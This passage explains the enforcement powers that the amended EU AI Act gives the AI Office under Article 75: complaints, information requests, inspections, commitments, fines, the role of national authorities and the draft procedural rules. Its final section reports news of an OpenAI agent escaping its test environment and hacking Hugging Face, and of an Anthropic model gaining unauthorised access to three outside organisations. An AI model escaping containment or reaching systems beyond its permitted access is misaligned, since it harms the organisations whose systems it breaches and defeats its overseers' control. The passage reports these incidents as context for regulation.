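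The change came from the Council. Cyprus, which chaired it in the first half of 2026, circulated a first redraft of the European Commission's proposal in January, and governments responded with 226 pages of comments and amendments. Agence Europe, in *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*, read these as a sign that governments increasingly wanted to regain control over the most sensitive parts of the text. By 12 February, Cyprus's second redraft had five new articles on investigations, inspections, commitments, fines and safeguards. It still required the Commission to "further define" the powers in an implementing act. Parliament's mandate also relied on such an act, but the final text dropped the general power to adopt one.

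The EU treaties probably explain why the AI Office's powers were not left to an implementing act. Parliament and the Council must settle the "essential elements" of a law themselves rather than leave them to the Commission. In 2012, the Court of Justice annulled rules that let border guards stop ships and detain people, because powers that interfere so heavily with fundamental rights need the legislature's approval. The power to enter a company's offices and seal its records raises a similar problem. Recital 33 uses the same term to explain why the final text had to "specify, complement, and frame certain essential elements" of the AI Office's powers. If the powers had stayed in an implementing act, the first company to face a large fine would probably have challenged that act.

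Under recital 33, the AI Office may not use its ordinary market surveillance powers to get round the conditions in the new articles.

The February redraft would have protected journalists' confidential material and documents covered by legal professional privilege. The final text has no such clause, though recital 33 requires the AI Office to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. EU courts already protect a company's correspondence with outside lawyers, so companies probably lose little.

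### From a complaint to an inspection

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), anyone can report a provider under the AI Office's supervision through an online complaint tool, and people who work with a provider can use a separate whistleblowing tool. For example, AI-generated images must carry machine-readable marks so that software can recognise them, and a user could complain if the marks on our company's images vanished whenever someone cropped the picture.

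The AI Office can also act on its own initiative or at a national authority's request. It needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach to open a formal investigation, and it must notify the company. It can use its powers before opening an investigation, so our company may receive questions without being under investigation.

The AI Office can ask for information in a simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, the answer must be correct and not misleading. A company must reply to a decision, but can challenge it before the Court of Justice of the European Union. It is unclear whether a company can be fined for an incomplete reply to a simple request, because Article 75a mentions such fines only for requests made by decision, while Article 75c allows them for any request.

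The AI Office can also order a company to give it access to the AI system, explain how it works and keep relevant data. Keeping the data matters because companies update chatbots often, and the version that led to the complaint may soon be gone.

If this is not enough, officials can carry out an inspection, remotely or on site. They may copy records, question staff and seal premises for as long as the inspection requires. The February redraft did not include the power to seal premises. Officials can enter only premises in the EU. If a company keeps its engineers in California, a visit to its Dublin office may reveal little, and the AI Office will depend on remote inspections and orders for information.

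In some countries, officials need a judge's permission to enter business premises. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious it is. But the judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the case file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. These rules follow EU competition law. The Commission had already used that law as its model in a 2025 paper for the Council of the EU on how national authorities would help with inspections.

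### Commitments, decisions and fines

Some cases will end without a ruling on whether the company broke the law. The company in our example might offer to replace its marking technique within three months. The AI Office can make this commitment binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks the commitment, if it supplied false or incomplete information, or if the facts change materially. A commitment can fix the problem sooner, but it gives other companies less guidance than a ruling on the old technique would.

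If the case continues, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings and explains the measures it is considering. The company can consult the file and reply. Under the product law rules that Article 75d applies, the company normally has at least ten working days to reply. If the AI Office then finds a breach, it must adopt a decision establishing the breach and, where relevant, order the company to comply within a reasonable period. It can also restrict the product or have it withdrawn or recalled. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it must formally close the case.

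The AI Office can also impose a fine. According to the website Agent Liability EU, Article 99 sets three ceilings, each a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The last column assumes that our company has a turnover of €100 billion.

| Breach | Ceiling | Maximum for our company |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €7 billion |
| Most other breaches | €15 million or 3% | €3 billion |
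| False or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €1 billion |

The defective image marks fall into the middle row. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The Omnibus extends this rule to slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, except when they engage in prohibited practices.

The AI Office can impose fines of up to 3% for more kinds of breach than national authorities can. Article 75c lets it do so for a breach of any provision of the AI Act. For national authorities, that ceiling applies to the duties listed in Article 99(4), and member states set their own penalties for other breaches. The list does not include the duty to support staff in learning about AI, for example, so our company could be fined up to 3% for neglecting that duty, while the company behind the recruitment tool would face whatever penalty its own country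 had chosen. This difference does not follow from any of the arguments for centralising supervision.

The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments, which build up daily until a company meets an obligation, such as admitting inspectors or carrying out a decision. The daily cap is "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", which is ambiguous. If "average daily" also applies to turnover, the cap for our company is about €13.7 million a day (5% of €100 billion divided by 365). If it does not, the cap is 5% of a year's turnover, or €5 billion a day.

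The smaller figure, €13.7 million a day, is almost certainly the right one. Under the larger one, a single day's delay could cost more than the maximum fine for the defective marks, even though the payments have to be proportionate. At the smaller figure, the payments would take about seven months to reach €3 billion. The Digital Services Act contains the same awkward phrase, and the February redraft already included it, so the negotiators had time to correct it. They also left "income" undefined. If it means profit, the cap could be much lower, and Article 75c has no rule for choosing between income and turnover.

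Our company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The AI Office may separately charge the company for the full cost of its work on the breach, including staff. The fine goes into the EU's general budget, so the AI Office does not profit from it directly.

### What national authorities keep

National authorities cannot fine our company as the chatbot's provider, but they can ask the AI Office to act. In a request under Article 75(2a), they must name the company, describe the facts and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspecting a breach. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it takes the case, it must keep the national authorities informed of major developments and the outcome.

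These requests go through the country's single point of contact. Article 75a also lets an authority with "reason to suspect" a breach send a request directly to the AI Office, but sets no deadline for the reply. The legislators did not explain why they wanted both routes.

The AI Office must notify the authority responsible for a national market before restricting a product there or having it withdrawn or recalled, but the authority cannot veto the decision. The AI Office must also consult national authorities "where appropriate", which the February redraft had made optional. When it requests information from a company, it sends a copy of the request to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based.

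Providers of high-risk systems normally report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office instead, which passes the information to the authority of the provider's home country. Suppose our company has its legal representative in Ireland, and its hiring tool causes a serious incident in Spain. Article 75(1a) requires the Office to inform the Irish authority but does not mention the Spanish one. The Office would presumably tell Spain anyway, because it has a general duty to cooperate with national authorities.

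National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also still get documents. For example, an equality body investigating discrimination by the hiring tool can ask the supervising authority for the documents it needs, and that authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. In the 2025 paper for the Council of the EU, the Commission confirmed that this duty would apply to the AI Office.

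National authorities must assist the AI Office, including with inspections. The final text does not include the grounds for refusal that Sweden wanted, but it appears to leave authorities a choice over the most demanding tasks. An authority "may" carry out an investigation on the AI Office's behalf, and the Office can borrow an authority's experts only if that authority agrees.

The final text also addresses the Dutch and Polish worries about access to police and court data. When an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist the AI Office. This falls short of the detailed limits on identifying people that Poland wanted.

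### Approval and testing before release

Some high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision, mainly biometric ones, need an outside assessment before they go on sale, and the AI Office is now responsible for that assessment. The proposal would have allowed the Commission to carry out the assessments itself, but the final text requires it to use notified bodies, the specialised organisations that already assess other products. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if a body does it badly.

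This change partly addresses Spain's concern about a conflict of interest, but the conflict remains because the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf.

The AI Office may also set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new systems under supervision before releasing them. A company that follows the agreed plan and the supervisor's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the AI Act. Member states must have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2027, but the EU-level one is optional. It would cover only systems the AI Office supervises, and smaller companies would get priority. Many of those systems come from very large companies, so the priority will mainly help small developers of models and small suppliers to the big platforms.

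### Which duties apply now

According to the European Commission, the AI Office has been able to enforce the bans on certain AI practices and the transparency rules since 2 August 2026. Since then, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have needed a label. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to generated content. Bans on nudifier apps and on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material took effect the same day.

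The postponed high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The second date matters less for Article 75, because the AI Office supervises such products only when they are part of a large platform. Until these dates, no system counts as high-risk, so the requirements for incident reports and assessments before sale do not cover any system.

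Even then, the high-risk requirements will not apply to a hiring tool that went on sale before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Frequent updates may bring many commercial tools under the rules sooner, but the AI Office and the companies will probably disagree about which updates are significant.

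### The draft rules on procedure

On 12 October 2026, the Commission published a draft implementing regulation for cases under Article 75. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* that the draft has nine articles on access to the file, business secrets and limitation periods. Consultation on the draft closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the regulation by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

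Under Article 75c, the AI Office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. In the draft, each of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a total of ten years. If our company stopped using the defective marks in January 2027, the AI Office would normally have until January 2032 to fine it, but with restarts it could have until January 2037.

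Rijo also reported that companies would see the file only through outside advisers. This would protect other companies' secrets, but it could make a technical case harder to defend because the engineers who built the system could not read the evidence.

Article 75c requires the implementing act to explain when the five-year limitation period restarts, and refers to Article 75d(3) for the power to adopt that act. But Article 75d(3) mentions only access to the file. Recital 33 covers both subjects, so a court would probably still accept the limitation rules.

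The Commission already has separate rules for cases about general-purpose models. They took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's web page *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which contains the official text.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office's first known enforcement steps concerned models. On 24 August 2026, it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but the AI Office sent them under the Commission's separate powers over models, not under Article 75a.

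In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the report, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied. Article 75 would be an awkward basis for such a case, because the rules for AI systems generally do not cover testing before a system goes on the market.

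The Commission has also continued to act against platforms under the Digital Services Act. On 3 December, it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The findings concern how Meta manages risks on Facebook and Instagram and do not allege a breach of the AI Act.

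No case under Article 75 appears to have become public by early December 2026. An unannounced case could exist, because the AI Office has to publish only its decisions on commitments, breaches and penalties. It can request information and open an investigation without announcing either.
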